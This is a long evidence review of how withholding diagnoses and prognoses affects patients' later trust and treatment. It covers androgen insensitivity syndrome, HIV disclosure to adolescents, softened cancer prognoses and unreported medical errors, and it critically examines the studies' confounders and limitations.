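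Diane Kemp, a 63-year-old social worker, wrote that she had always known there was a secret about her. She had countless hours of psychiatric treatment, which she thought failed because her psychiatrist also believed in keeping patients ignorant. Although she had stopped trusting some professionals, she went to social workers and counsellors when she learned the name of her condition decades later, and found them excellent.

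The only doctor among the correspondents, the gynaecologist Karl Irwin, supported Natarajan. He had seen three patients with the syndrome in 35 years and said all three had done well. He added that one of them understood the biology much better than the others and had no trouble accepting it, which does not support secrecy.

Conn and colleagues describe a woman who was extremely angry at first when she learned the truth, but continued to attend their clinic. She came to them at 40, having been told the story about the single ovary when she was 17. A psychologist had written in her notes that she "should never be told the true diagnosis." Her new doctor asked whether she had ever wondered why she had no womb. She said yes, and quickly added that she was sure doctors had withheld something. A specialist then explained her diagnosis.

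This deception had lasted 23 years, compared with nine for Groveman. The outcome may have differed because a clinician chose to tell this patient, first checked that she was curious, and could answer her questions immediately. She was also older, which may have mattered, or she may simply have been a different kind of person, and the account comes from clinicians who had a stake in the outcome. When they discussed her case beforehand, a visiting professor told them about another patient, who became deeply troubled after hearing her genotype and died by suicide. One report can't establish that learning her genotype led to the suicide, but it does show that Morris's fear was not absurd.

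The clinicians decided to tell her largely because they expected her to find out anyway. A new partner might ask about her scars, a member of staff might let something slip, or she might request her file, all of which had already happened with other patients at their clinic. The clinicians also searched Google for "absent uterus" and got 104,000 results, many of the first ones about her condition. The patients Morris was writing for would have needed a medical library to find that information.

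### Later trust, hormone treatment and support groups

Alderson and colleagues interviewed eight women with androgen insensitivity syndrome, twice each. None had known her chromosome pattern until adulthood, and seven described secrecy in their medical care. Six believed that doctors had deliberately used language to keep the truth from them. When one asked whether she was genetically male or female, her doctor kept answering that she was "phenotypically" female, which was true of her appearance but did not answer her question.

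The secrecy affected how some patients dealt with doctors afterwards. One woman said that if her doctor had been more open, she probably wouldn't be so afraid of going to see him. Another brought a list of questions to an appointment to read her records, but the doctor kept the file and gave her edited answers. Yet one woman still credited her doctors with good intentions, because she supposed they had wanted to spare her the fear of being a freak. She also rather liked one brusque, old-fashioned doctor.

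The evidence on hormone treatment is thinner. One of the eight stopped taking her hormones for a time because, she said, taking them felt strange and she wanted to be normal. She did not connect it with a discovery. Groveman's letter describes avoiding doctors altogether rather than refusing a particular tablet. Nobody seems to have measured whether women with the syndrome take oestrogen less reliably after they learn of a deception.

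The anonymous letter-writer had been in contact with dozens of women with the syndrome, and said all of them had suspected that the explanations they had been given were false. They had learned the truth from textbooks, magazine articles, university classes or more open doctors, though women who never learned it would not have been writing to her. A month after Natarajan's essay, the journal published *AIS support group established* (1996), a notice for a new Canadian group. That same year, the newsletter of the Intersex Society of North America printed *Medical ethics and truth-telling*, a reply to the essay, beside a letter from a reader who felt grief and rage at the lies, and relief that she might not be the only one.

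All eight of Alderson and colleagues' participants belonged to a British support group, so the interviews leave out anyone who tried such a group and disliked it. Some cried through their first meeting. One said the group was the only place where she could be emotional about her condition, because she ended up feeling sorry for the doctor or not discussing it with her mother. Another looked around the room and couldn't tell who had the syndrome, which was reassuring in a way a doctor's word could hardly have been by then.

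The women differed in how much information they wanted. One had sensed a secret but was afraid to push too far. Another thought she could have coped with the truth in "bite size portions", while a third said that hearing it in monthly instalments made it seem worse than it was. Some had also picked up the doctors' habits. One sometimes said "ovaries" when she meant testes because she feared how people would react.

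Surveys add little about trust, because a woman can be well and still distrust the doctors who misled her. Alderson and colleagues mention two earlier follow-ups, each of 14 patients, that found reasonably good psychological wellbeing or satisfactory outcomes overall. In one, most of the women had received counselling.

### What changed after 2006

A 2006 international consensus statement on these conditions replaced the word "intersex" with "disorders of sex development". According to *Navigating Surgical Decision Making in Disorders of Sex Development (DSD)*, it recommended that a team including psychologists or psychiatrists care for each patient. It also treated disclosure as a gradual process for clinicians and parents to plan together from diagnosis. Conn and colleagues had already described disclosure as established practice in 2005, so the statement did not start the move towards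 openness, but it gave clinicians a common standard and made somebody responsible for helping the patient after she heard the news.

In surveys, North American specialists have increasingly favored telling patients. *Recommendations for 46,XY Disorders/Differences of Sex Development Across Two Decades* reports that a substantial minority of clinicians advised against it in 2003, especially when the child's upbringing did not match the chromosomes, but only three respondents did in 2020. *Recommendations for 46,XX Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia Across Two Decades* covers a related condition in which a child with XX chromosomes may have male-looking genitals. For severe cases in which the family raised the child as a boy, the share of specialists who would reveal the chromosomes before age 18 rose from 68% to 90% over three surveys.

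These figures come from a questionnaire about what specialists recommend, and patients describe slower change. Most of the young people interviewed for *A Life Course Perspective on the Sexual Development of Young Intersex People* heard their diagnosis from parents or doctors in their teens, so they didn't have to discover it themselves in a library. But *A quality of heart, of presence, and of really caring*, a Canadian paper, reports that patients see little change in how clinicians communicate with them. *Imagining and Preventing the Future Existence of Bodies* also describes parents and doctors who are still reluctant to tell children the facts.

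Even when a child is told her diagnosis, her family's reaction can affect how she takes it. One young person in the *Life Course* interviews remembered her grandfather coming in after the diagnosis, panicking and in tears. She had never seen him cry before, and concluded that something was very wrong with her.

### Children who take HIV medicine without knowing why

About 1.75 million people aged 10 to 19 were living with HIV in 2020, nearly 90% of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to *Predictors and consequences of HIV status disclosure to adolescents living with HIV* (Edun, Shenderovich and colleagues, 2022). Surveys in southern Africa suggest that as many as two-thirds acquired it from their mothers around birth. Daily antiretroviral tablets control the virus only if the child keeps taking them. The World Health Organization recommends that adults explain the illness in stages and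 name it by age 12. The share of these children who know they have HIV ranges from 9% to 72% across studies.

Parents and other carers who withhold an HIV diagnosis usually say that the child is too young or that the news would be too distressing. Odiachi (2017), in *The Impact of Disclosure on Health and Related Outcomes*, notes that parents also keep quiet to protect the family's name, because many people associate HIV with promiscuity. A child who told the neighbours could also reveal the mother's status, since the mother of a child with HIV usually has it too.

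Keeping the diagnosis secret can interfere with treatment. A small child takes whatever an adult gives them, but a teenager who feels well and has never been told why they need the tablets may stop taking them. *Contemporary issues on the epidemiology and antiretroviral adherence of HIV-infected adolescents* describes a Ugandan study of 42 young people, only 29% of whom knew their full diagnosis. Adherence was poorer among those who did not know, and often depended completely on the carer. If the carer falls ill or works late, the young person may miss a dose because nobody else knows why it matters.

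Knowing that they have HIV also creates difficulties for adolescents. Some skip doses at boarding school or in foster homes because they are afraid that somebody will see the tablets and guess their diagnosis.

How children learn probably matters as well. When an adult plans the conversation, they name the virus, explain what the tablets do and answer questions, ideally after several simpler conversations. A girl who recognises her tablets on a clinic poster, or looks up the name on the label, gets the diagnosis without the explanation. She also learns that her family had not told her, and she may not feel able to ask them why. Smith's *4 risks that arise when parents withhold diagnosis from a child* summarises ethical advice about a hypothetical nine-year-old with leukaemia who could learn the truth from a relative, a voicemail or her own medical record. Such a child may already sense a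 secret and join the adults in pretending there isn't one. The advice is that doctors should agree to withhold a diagnosis only for a fixed period, and should tell the parents so.

Research on HIV has mostly left out accidental discovery. Odiachi's review excluded studies in which children found out by accident because the effect might differ. Two interview studies come closer to addressing it. Khangale, Raliphaswa and Tshililo (2022), in *HIV Status Disclosure to Adolescents Who Are Perinatally Infected*, spoke to South African adolescents who had been taking antiretrovirals without knowing their status. Appiah, Kroidl and colleagues (2019), in *A Phenomenological Account of HIV Disclosure Experiences of Children and Adolescents*, interviewed 30 young people in Ghana about how they learned theirs. Such interviews can describe a discovery well, but they can't show whether finding out by accident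 makes children take their medicine less reliably than planned telling does.

### Whether children who know take their medicine more reliably

Comparisons at a single point in time mostly favour telling children their diagnosis. *Prevalence, socio-demographics and service use determinants associated with disclosure of HIV/AIDS status*, a systematic review, pooled seven such studies with between 39 and 792 participants each. Children who took their medicine reliably had 2.59 times the odds of knowing their diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.42). At that odds ratio, if 60% of children who don't know their diagnosis take their medicine reliably, about 80% of those who know it do.

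The gap can look even larger in a single clinic sample. *Caregiver-Related Factors Associated with HIV Status Disclosure and Treatment-Related Indicators* covers 87 pairs of carers and children in rural South Africa. Adherence to treatment was good for 87% of the children who knew they had HIV and 46% of those who did not. The virus was suppressed in 74% of those who knew and 29% of those who did not. But the children who knew were also older, and 82% took their medicine without help, compared with 33% of the others.

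Age can distort these comparisons in either direction. Suppose 90% of younger children and 60% of older ones take their tablets reliably, whether or not they know their diagnosis. If the two groups are the same size, and 20% of the younger children and 80% of the older ones know their diagnosis, then 66% of the children who know will take their tablets reliably, compared with 84% of those who don't. Telling children will look harmful even though it has no effect. If older children were more reliable than younger ones, telling them would look helpful instead.

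A Tanzanian study, *Factors Associated with HIV Status Disclosure and Its Effect on Treatment Adherence*, found that participants aged 14 to 17 had less than a tenth of the odds of good adherence to treatment that younger ones had. Children who knew their diagnosis had 4.5 times the odds of good adherence of those who did not, and this rose to about eight times after the researchers adjusted for age and other factors. These estimates are very imprecise, and the confidence interval around the 4.5 figure runs from 1 to 20.

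A child's health or adherence may also influence whether adults disclose the diagnosis. In Ghana, *Disclosure and health-related outcomes among children living with HIV and their caregivers* found that carers' wish for better adherence helped predict whether they told the child. A cohort study in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, *24-Month Clinical, Immuno-Virological Outcomes, and HIV Status Disclosure in Adolescents*, found that adolescents in Lomé who already knew their status when they joined did worse over two years. It found no such link in Abidjan. The researchers thought that advanced illness had prompted adults in Lomé to tell them.

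Odiachi reviewed 15 studies, some of which followed children over time, and their results conflict. The CD4 count in the table measures the immune cells that HIV destroys.

| Country | Children with HIV | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 325 | Death or a falling CD4 count | Worse among children who did not know |
| United States | 395 | Quality of life before and after learning | No significant change |
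| United States | 2,298 | First psychiatric admission | About six times the rate among children who knew |
| Puerto Rico | 40 | Adherence, as the children reported it | 58% reported an improvement after learning |
| Kenya | 792 | Adherence and symptoms of depression | Children who knew reported better adherence, but their carers reported more depression |

Edun and colleagues provide the best longitudinal evidence. They traced young people from all 52 HIV clinics in one district of South Africa, interviewed 813 who had acquired the virus around birth, and followed up twice over the next four years. They counted participants as adherent if they reported missing no doses in the past week. They took viral loads from clinic records and defined suppression as fewer than 1,000 copies per millilitre. They asked adolescents who did not know their diagnosis about "illness" and "medication" to avoid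 revealing it.

Over the whole study, participants' knowing their diagnosis made no detectable difference to adherence (odds ratio 1.04, interval 0.80 to 1.36). The odds ratio for viral suppression was 0.90 (interval 0.19 to 4.27). Many participants had no recent test, so this interval is too wide to rule out a large benefit or a large harm.

Adolescents who had only just learned their diagnosis did worse. Among the 131 who found out between the first and second interviews, adherence fell from 70% to 59%. Among the 151 who still did not know, it rose from 62% to 71%. Groups with unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average, which might have closed the original gap between these two but wouldn't normally reverse it. Shock or shame may have led some adolescents to skip their tablets, or adults may have told them because they had started to miss doses after the first interview.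 Anxiety fell in both groups, but it fell less among those who had learned, though this difference was just short of statistical significance. For the 40 who learned between the second and third interviews, there was no reliable difference in adherence or mental health.

Other studies that followed adolescents over time differ on what happens after they learn their diagnosis. Edun and colleagues cite one from Botswana in which adherence declined significantly, although it had no comparison group. *Diagnosis disclosure to adolescents living with HIV in rural Kenya*, a study of 96 patients who learned at an average age of 12, reports better adherence and immune health.

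Much of this evidence relies on self-reports, which tend to overstate adherence. Haberer, Cook and colleagues (2011), in *Excellent Adherence to Antiretrovirals in HIV+ Zambian Children*, used better measures, following 96 children for about two years with electronic monitors and unannounced pill counts at home. If researchers used these methods before and after adolescents learned their diagnosis, they could tell whether the drop in South Africa was real and how long it lasted.

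In principle, randomised trials avoid confounding by age because chance decides which families get help with telling the child. *Factors associated with caregiver compliance to an HIV disclosure intervention* describes a trial in Kenya that randomised eight clinics, with 285 pairs of carers and children. Families at some clinics received counselling and written materials to help them tell the child, and the children could join support groups afterwards. According to Edun and colleagues, depression was more common in that group at six months, but there was no difference at 12, 18 or 24 months. In Ghana, Radcliffe, Sam and colleagues (2020), in *Sankofa pediatric HIV disclosure intervention did not worsen depression scores in children*, tested another programme of planned telling and found no such harm. These results are encouraging for children who are told in a prepared conversation and supported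 afterwards, but not for those who work out their diagnosis from a label without either.

### How the two conditions compare

A few women with androgen insensitivity have described how discovering their diagnosis affected their trust, but nobody measured their trust or hormone use before they found out. The HIV studies have hundreds of participants and repeated measurements, but they seldom record how a child found out. Edun and colleagues counted adolescents as newly aware if they did not know their diagnosis at one interview and knew it at the next, so the 131 in this group could include both adolescents told by a counsellor and adolescents who overheard a relative.

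None of the HIV studies that measured adherence also measured whether the children still trusted the people who had withheld the diagnosis. The fall in adherence in South Africa might reflect distrust, but it might equally reflect grief or fear that a friend would see the tablets. Stable adherence wouldn't prove that trust had survived either, since a 13-year-old whose grandmother hands her a tablet every evening has little choice about taking it. Groveman's 18 years without seeing a doctor are better evidence about trust, because she was an adult and could have gone.

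The two conditions also usually differ in who withheld the truth. With androgen insensitivity, doctors invented the story about septic ovaries, and several of the women became wary of doctors. With HIV, a parent or grandparent usually decides whether to tell the child, so she might distrust her family but still believe the nurse, unless she realises the nurse knew too.

It would not be hard for researchers to collect the data needed to distinguish the effects of discovering a diagnosis from those of being told. In a cohort like the South African one, interviewers could ask each newly aware adolescent who told them or how they found out, and whether they had already guessed. Researchers could then compare adolescents of the same age to see whether those who found out for themselves missed more doses, or stopped coming to the clinic more often, than those who were told.

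## Cancer patients told less than their doctors knew

A relative sometimes discovers what doctors concealed about a cancer, and by then the patient may be dead. In *Why didn't they tell us the truth?*, Wolvaardt (2019) interviewed an accountant, Joseph, whose wife, Rose, had died after about five months of treatment (their names and circumstances are changed). Two weeks after the death, the family doctor told Joseph that the size of the tumour and the speed of Rose's decline did not make sense, and that he should get the hospital's notes. The notes showed that a small tumour had been visible on a scan more than a year earlier. The radiologist, who was working a 16-hour shift, had missed it.

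Joseph thought Rose would have forgiven the mistake. But he believed every specialist who had opened the file since must have noticed the old scan and said nothing, and he couldn't accept that. Rose spent her last months having aggressive treatment that he believes she would have refused if she had known. He decided that the doctors had cared only about protecting themselves and each other, and the case went to court.

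Joseph may well be right about the doctors' motives. They had a colleague's error to hide, so their silence probably protected them rather than Rose. But he had repeatedly asked them what was going on, and because nobody told him, he had to work out their reasons for himself. The family of a patient whose doctor kept quiet out of kindness could easily be in the same position.

Uchida and Okada, in *Suspected advanced gall bladder cancer, the obligation to disclose and medical discretion*, describe a Japanese doctor who lied to a patient for her own sake. The patient, a nurse, went to a hospital with stomach pain in January 1983. The doctor strongly suspected advanced gallbladder cancer but told her that she had gallstones and needed surgery. She had a trip and some work coming up, so she postponed her admission to April, then never went. She got worse in June, when another hospital found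 the cancer, and she died in December.

Her husband and children sued the first hospital, arguing that the lie had denied her the chance of proper treatment. They lost in three courts, ending with Japan's Supreme Court in 1995. The court held that in 1983, doctors who suspected cancer in a patient they hardly knew generally gave a different diagnosis to spare the patient a shock.

The court also accepted that the nurse had stayed out of hospital because the false diagnosis reassured her. She believed she had gallstones, which can usually wait until after a trip. She apparently still trusted her doctor when she ignored his advice, which is another reason not to use adherence as a measure of trust. Nobody can say whether an earlier operation would have saved her. Takanami (2002), in *Cancer Disclosure from Recent Medical Malpractice Cases in Japan*, thinks that better-organised staff would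 at least have contacted her or her family when she didn't come back.

### How often doctors soften a prognosis

Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2012), in *Survey Shows That at Least Some Physicians Are Not Always Open*, report on a 2009 survey of 1,891 practising American doctors. According to I.M. Matters (2012), a magazine for internists, more than 55% said they often or sometimes described a patient's prognosis more positively than the facts warranted. The journalist O'Reilly (2012) reports that they had done so within the previous year.

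The survey measured how many doctors softened a prognosis, not how often they did it, so it doesn't show how many patients hear one. It covered seven specialties, and cancer doctors may behave differently from other doctors. It also counted only doctors who realised they were being too positive and were willing to admit it.

About one doctor in ten admitted telling a patient something untrue in the past year, according to CBS News. So roughly four-fifths or more of the doctors who gave overly optimistic prognoses did not count them as untruths. The negotiators in *Artful paltering* also judged their own misleading statements leniently. The researchers did not ask doctors for their reasons, though Iezzoni suggested that some may have wanted to give people hope.

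In some countries doctors often withhold the diagnosis itself. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and quality of life in cancer patients* (2009) estimates that about 80% of doctors in Iran do not tell patients they have cancer, although most patients want to know. In a Korean survey, *Experience and perspectives of end-of-life care discussion and physician orders* (2023), 56% of doctors said they always or mostly talk to patients about a terminal diagnosis, and 74% said they tell the family first. Families sometimes find out late too. The Iranian paper cites a Swedish study of 907 men whose wives had died of cancer, in which 41% of the men either learned that the illness was incurable only in the last week of their wife's life or never learned it.

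*Discordance between Perceived and Actual Cancer Stage among Cancer Patients in Korea* (2014) found that only 57% of patients correctly stated how advanced their cancer was, and that half of those with advanced cancer thought it was at an earlier stage. It suggests that doctors may give these patients less detail partly for fear of losing their trust.

### Why patients prefer the more hopeful doctor

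Patients seem to trust a hopeful doctor more, at least at first. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed two four-minute videos to each of 100 patients with advanced cancer at a clinic in Houston. In both videos, an actor playing a doctor spoke to a woman with advanced cancer who had already had several kinds of chemotherapy and was too frail to be a good candidate for more. In one video, the doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatments. In the other, he added vague remarks about possible future treatments and said she might be able to have more if she grew stronger.

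Tanco and colleagues tried to keep everything else the same. Each script had five empathetic statements, and the doctors used the same body language. Two actors of similar age and appearance recorded both scripts, and each patient saw one actor give the hopeful message and the other give the blunter one, in random order.

After watching both videos, 57 patients preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. The more optimistic doctor's median score was 15 on a compassion scale from 0 to 50, where lower scores mean more compassion, and the other doctor's was 23. Sixty-three patients rated the more optimistic doctor as trustworthy and 39 rated the other that way. Seventy-three called the more optimistic doctor able, compared with 50 for the other, although nothing in the more hopeful script showed greater skill.

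The order of the videos affected these ratings about as much as what the doctor said. Whichever doctor patients saw second got a median compassion score of 14, compared with 23 for the one they saw first. Tanco and colleagues had seen the same pattern in two earlier trials, but it doesn't appear in every study of this kind.

Nobody told the patients afterwards which doctor had given the more accurate picture, so the trial did not measure how finding out would affect their trust. The hopeful doctor also said nothing plainly false. And the patients were judging strangers in a video, while people might take bad news differently from a doctor they have known for years.

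In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern among 1,193 American patients who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. Chemotherapy can prolong life in such cases, usually by weeks or months, but it can't cure the cancer. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked the patients how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their own doctors. Only "not at all likely" counted as accurate, and about 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave another answer or said they didn't know.

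The patients also rated how well their doctors listened, explained things, gave information, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. Those who gave the highest ratings were the most likely to be wrong about a cure.

| Rating of doctors' communication (out of 100) | Lung cancer patients with inaccurate answers | Colorectal cancer patients with inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 61% | 72% |
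| 80 to 99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjusting for other differences, Weeks and colleagues found that patients who gave their doctors a perfect rating for communication had 1.90 times the odds of an inaccurate answer compared with patients who rated them below 80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72). They took this as a sign that patients think more optimistic doctors communicate better, and warned that honest oncologists might score worse wherever hospitals measure quality by patient ratings.

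But nobody recorded what the doctors said, and Weeks and colleagues note that oncologists usually do tell patients when a cancer is incurable. One study they cite found that doctors and patients often moved quickly from the prognosis to the treatment schedule, which let both avoid dwelling on the prognosis. A patient can leave such a conversation with false hope even though nobody lied. Hopeful people may also rate everything higher. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol argued that patients who say a cure is likely may be expressing a positive attitude rather than estimating their chances.

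A mistaken belief in a cure can affect decisions about treatment. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with advanced cancer would accept toxic treatment for a 1% chance of a cure, but not for a substantially longer life without one. A patient who learns too late that there was never a chance of a cure might reasonably feel, as Joseph did, that somebody else had made the decision. But many patients may never learn this. Patients whose first course of chemotherapy had ended were not reliably less likely to think it could cure them than patients who were still having it.

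### When the hopeful doctor's patient gets worse

Tanco's group later tested whether a bad outcome changes what patients think of an optimistic doctor. In *The effect of message content and clinical outcome on patients' perceptions* (Tanco, Azhar and colleagues, 2017), 128 patients with advanced cancer watched videos of a more or a less optimistic doctor, rated him, read that the patient in the video had got worse, and rated him again.

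| Rating | Change for the more optimistic doctor | Change for the less optimistic doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Professionalism | −0.88 | −0.76 |
| Overall impression | −0.79 | −1.17 |
| Preference for him as their own doctor | −0.29 | No fall reported |

Patients still thought the optimistic doctor was compassionate, but they were somewhat less inclined to choose him for themselves or their families. This is roughly what we would expect if patients given a softened prognosis still trust the doctor's good intentions but stop relying on his word. Levine and Schweitzer found a similar split in their coin-flip experiments.

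But the less optimistic doctor's ratings also fell, and the overall impression of him fell by more. He had given the woman no false hope, so some of the damage must have come from the bad news itself. Patients also learned only that the woman had got worse, not that the optimistic doctor had known she would, so they may have thought he had made an honest mistake. The trial therefore comes closer than the first one to measuring the effect of a discovery, but patients still didn't find out that a doctor had withheld what he knew.

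### Patients who work out the truth for themselves

For *Experiences and attitudes of patients with terminal cancer*, Yun and colleagues (2010) interviewed 481 Korean patients and 381 family carers shortly after a doctor had diagnosed the patient's illness as terminal. According to HealthDay, 83% of the carers but only 58% of the patients knew that the illness was terminal. Patients who had heard this directly from a doctor or relative had a better quality of life, less emotional distress and fewer symptoms than those who had learned it by chance or guessed it.

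Patients mostly guess because they are getting worse, so these results are weaker evidence for telling people than they seem. A man in severe pain is more likely than a comfortable one to guess that he is dying, and more likely to be distressed however he learns it. The difference in symptoms suggests that something like this happened, since a frank conversation doesn't relieve pain by itself. It might help indirectly, if patients who know they are dying get palliative care sooner. None of these outcomes measures trust.

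*Psychological process from hospitalization to death among uninformed terminal liver cancer patients* (Maeda, Hagihara and colleagues, 2006) describes in more detail how patients' relationships changed as they became suspicious. The study followed 59 men with terminal liver cancer in a Japanese hospital whose policy was not to tell such patients their diagnosis. All 59 died without being told. Maeda interviewed each man at least 15 times, for about an hour and a half each time.

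At first the men were puzzled that the explanations they got didn't match how ill they felt, then they became angry with their doctors and families for telling them so little. Within about six months of entering hospital, they were refusing to talk to either and turned to the interviewer for information. One told her, "I won't question anyone else about it anymore, just you."

The researcher was also withholding information. She knew that all the patients in the study were terminally ill, but told them she was studying patient satisfaction. When they asked about their condition, she said the hospital would not disclose such information to a third party. The men had given up on their doctors and turned to someone who listened to them but was no more open.

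After about seven months, the men were sure they had cancer, and they began talking to their families again. In their last months they seemed peaceful and affectionate, and one said he appreciated that nobody had told him about the cancer until the last minute.

It is hard to know how far to trust this happy ending. The men were dying and needed their families, so they had strong reasons to make peace even if they had not forgiven anyone. Maeda and colleagues acknowledge that more than 20 hours of sympathetic conversation may also have helped. They also found it odd that every man went through the same stages in the same order. And they left out 25 other men who had learned their diagnosis by asking staff or relatives, and who could have shown how patients react when somebody confirms what they suspect.

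Some patients who find out may mind the news more than the concealment. Takanami describes a case that came before a court in Nagoya in 1983, about a man who learned he had lung cancer from his doctor's careless remark. The complaint was that learning the diagnosis had harmed him psychologically, not that the doctor had kept it from him. In another case, the relatives of a 77-year-old with terminal lung cancer regretted, as Joseph did, how they had spent the time that was left. They complained that they would have cared for the patient more attentively if they had known the diagnosis. In 1996 a court in Akita decided that the doctor had been entitled to keep it from the patient but was at fault for not telling the family.

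### Whether the news or the concealment causes the distress

Patients who know they are dying sometimes seem worse off than patients who don't. Maeda and colleagues contrast the peaceful last months of the Japanese men in their study with the almost emotionless acceptance that the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross had described among dying patients in the United States who knew their diagnosis. They caution that the two groups are hard to compare. The patients lived in different countries, about three decades apart, and only the Japanese men had regular visits from an interviewer.

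Even a careful comparison between patients who know they are dying and patients who don't would mostly measure the effect of bad news. A man who believes he has a minor liver complaint isn't upset about dying, and he isn't upset about the lie either, because he hasn't discovered it. So if the patients who know are more distressed, that isn't evidence that concealment is harmless. Yun and colleagues' comparison is more useful because all the patients in it knew they were dying. Those who had been told directly did better than those who had guessed, but the second group was probably sicker, which could explain some of the difference.

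Measures of satisfaction can be just as ambiguous. *Attitudes toward Telling the Truth to Cancer Patients in Iran* (2017) cites a survey in which 69% of patients were dissatisfied with the information they received from clinicians. Some may have suspected that their doctors were hiding something, but others may have known their diagnosis and wanted to hear more about side effects.

### Whether frank doctors lose their patients' trust

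Doctors may withhold a prognosis because they fear that being frank would lose them the patient's trust. The first Houston trial suggests that it might, but cohort research on advanced cancer is more reassuring. Patients whose doctors have discussed life expectancy with them tend to have more realistic expectations, and their emotional wellbeing and relationship with the doctor tend to be no worse than those of other patients.

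The trial differed from ordinary care in two ways that reconcile these results. Patients in the trial saw two doctors give the same woman different messages within a few minutes, which made the blunter doctor look harsh by comparison. Most patients have one oncologist and never hear the more cheerful version another might have given. They also see that oncologist many times, so a doctor who gives bad news can show at later visits that he still cares about them.

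The cohort findings may still make frankness look safer than it is, because doctors choose whom to be frank with. They may pick patients who have asked for a prognosis or with whom they already get on well. If so, the results show that frankness does little harm to patients who want it, but are weaker evidence about those who would rather not know.

A doctor can be frank and still be hopeful. Hopeful remarks don't seem to make patients more likely to misjudge their chances, but patients who hear at least one clearly pessimistic statement are more likely to agree with their oncologist about the chance of a cure. In the Houston videos, the hopeful doctor could have said plainly that he did not expect the woman to recover enough for more treatment, and then discussed what they would do if she did. Nobody has tested whether patients would like him less for it.

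Doctors can also ask patients in advance how much they want to know. Takanami describes a Japanese cancer centre that in 1995 began asking every new outpatient whether they would want to be told if they had cancer. If a patient said no, a doctor who withheld the diagnosis was following the patient's wishes instead of guessing. But Takanami notes that a patient's wishes may change after the first appointment. Someone who said no while expecting good news may feel differently after three months of unexplained tests.

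## Patients who were not told about a medical error

Doctors who keep quiet about a medical error are usually protecting themselves, a colleague or their hospital, as Joseph believed his wife's specialists were. Concern for the patient may also be a reason, but fear of a lawsuit is probably a more common one. These cases still help show what happens when doctors withhold information for a patient's own good, because researchers have measured trust and later use of health care better among these patients than among those whose doctors hid a diagnosis or prognosis.

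Research cited in *Recognition of medical error* (Miziara and Miziara, 2025) suggests that doctors tell patients about only 30% of harmful errors.

### What patients and families in Massachusetts remembered

The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, is named after a newspaper columnist who died of a massive chemotherapy overdose in 1994. In the center's *Medical errors cause more than physical harm*, a staff member recalls that Lehman kept saying something felt wrong and was told, "Don't worry." Her hospital discovered the overdose about two months after her death and told her family.

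In 2018 the agency commissioned telephone interviews with 253 people who said that they or a relative had experienced a medical error in roughly the past six years. One woman had surgery for kidney stones she didn't have because somebody misread a scan. The surgeon nicked her appendix, which led to more operations and an infection. She would have known that something had gone wrong even if no doctor had told her.

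Prentice, Bell and colleagues (2020) analysed the interviews in *Association of open communication and the emotional and behavioural impact*, and the Betsy Lehman Center's *The Financial and Human Cost of Medical Error* (2019) explains how the interviewers found these people. A 2017 survey reached 5,001 randomly chosen households. A year later, interviewers called back people who had reported an error, and 130 of them reported one again. They also called people who had reported no error, and 123 of these now reported one. About a third of the 253 described an error in their own care, and the rest described one in a relative's.

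The interviewers asked whether anyone at the place where the error happened had acknowledged it. They also asked whether anyone on the care team had:

- spoken openly and truthfully about it
- spoken about it in a way that was easy to understand
- given the information needed to understand its effects on the patient's health
- offered a chance to ask questions
- offered a chance to express feelings about it

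Of the respondents, 34% answered no to all six questions and 24% answered yes to at least five. Massachusetts law requires providers to disclose errors that cause significant harm and encourages them to apologise, but only 19% of respondents remembered an apology.

Two-thirds of all respondents said the error had made them less trusting when they received health care, and 3% said it had made them more trusting. Among those whose error had happened three to six years earlier, 57% still avoided the doctor or facility involved at least sometimes. More than a third of all respondents sometimes or always avoided medical care in general.

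People who remembered an open conversation were doing much better than those who remembered none.

| At the time of the interview | No communication | Open communication |
|---|---|---|
| Still angry | 50% | 7% |
| Still sad | 39% | 3% |
| Still depressed | 33% | 4% |
| Still felt abandoned or betrayed by the doctor | 36% | 0% |
| Still anxious | 37% | 23% |
| Avoided the doctor or the facility involved | 78% to 80% | 21% to 30% |
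| Avoided medical care in general | 45% | 26% |

Prentice and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the groups, such as how much physical and financial harm the error had done. People who reported open communication still had much lower odds of lasting sadness, depression and feelings of betrayal, and were less likely to avoid the doctor or facility. The differences in anxiety and in avoidance of medical care in general were not reliable.

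Open communication also made no reliable difference to whether people had lost trust, although it made a large difference to whether they went back. This may be because the question about trust covered health care in general. A woman may decide that her surgeon is honest and return to him, yet trust hospitals less because his honest account confirmed that they make serious mistakes. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, his openness is evidence of his integrity but does not restore her belief in the health system's ability.

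The survey may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect on trust. Only about 60 people reported open communication, and about 86 reported none. By a rough calculation, the difference between those groups in the share who had lost trust would have had to be about 15 percentage points to be statistically significant.

Loss of trust was about as common among people who had experienced an error three to six years earlier as among those who had experienced one within the past year. This suggests that trust doesn't recover quickly, but the evidence compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time.

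### Whether silence caused the avoidance

Some patients may have left their doctors because no one told them about the error, but others may not have been told because they never returned to the clinic, which gave the doctor no chance to explain. Interviewers asked about the conversation and the patient's feelings in the same call, so someone still furious with a hospital may have forgotten a junior doctor's attempt to explain.

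People in this survey did not reliably remember even whether an error had happened. Interviewers reached 191 people who had reported an error in 2017, and 61 of them reported none a year later. Another 88 people described an error more than a year old that they had not mentioned in 2017. People probably also misremembered some of what staff said about the errors.

The severity of the error could produce the same pattern even if silence had no effect. A serious error leaves a patient sadder and more reluctant to go back, and it gives the hospital more reason to fear a lawsuit and say little. Prentice and colleagues adjusted for severity, but they had to rely on broad answers such as whether the patient's health got "somewhat worse" or "much worse". They also could not adjust for how the doctor had behaved before the error, and doctors who explain their mistakes well are probably good at talking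 to patients in general.

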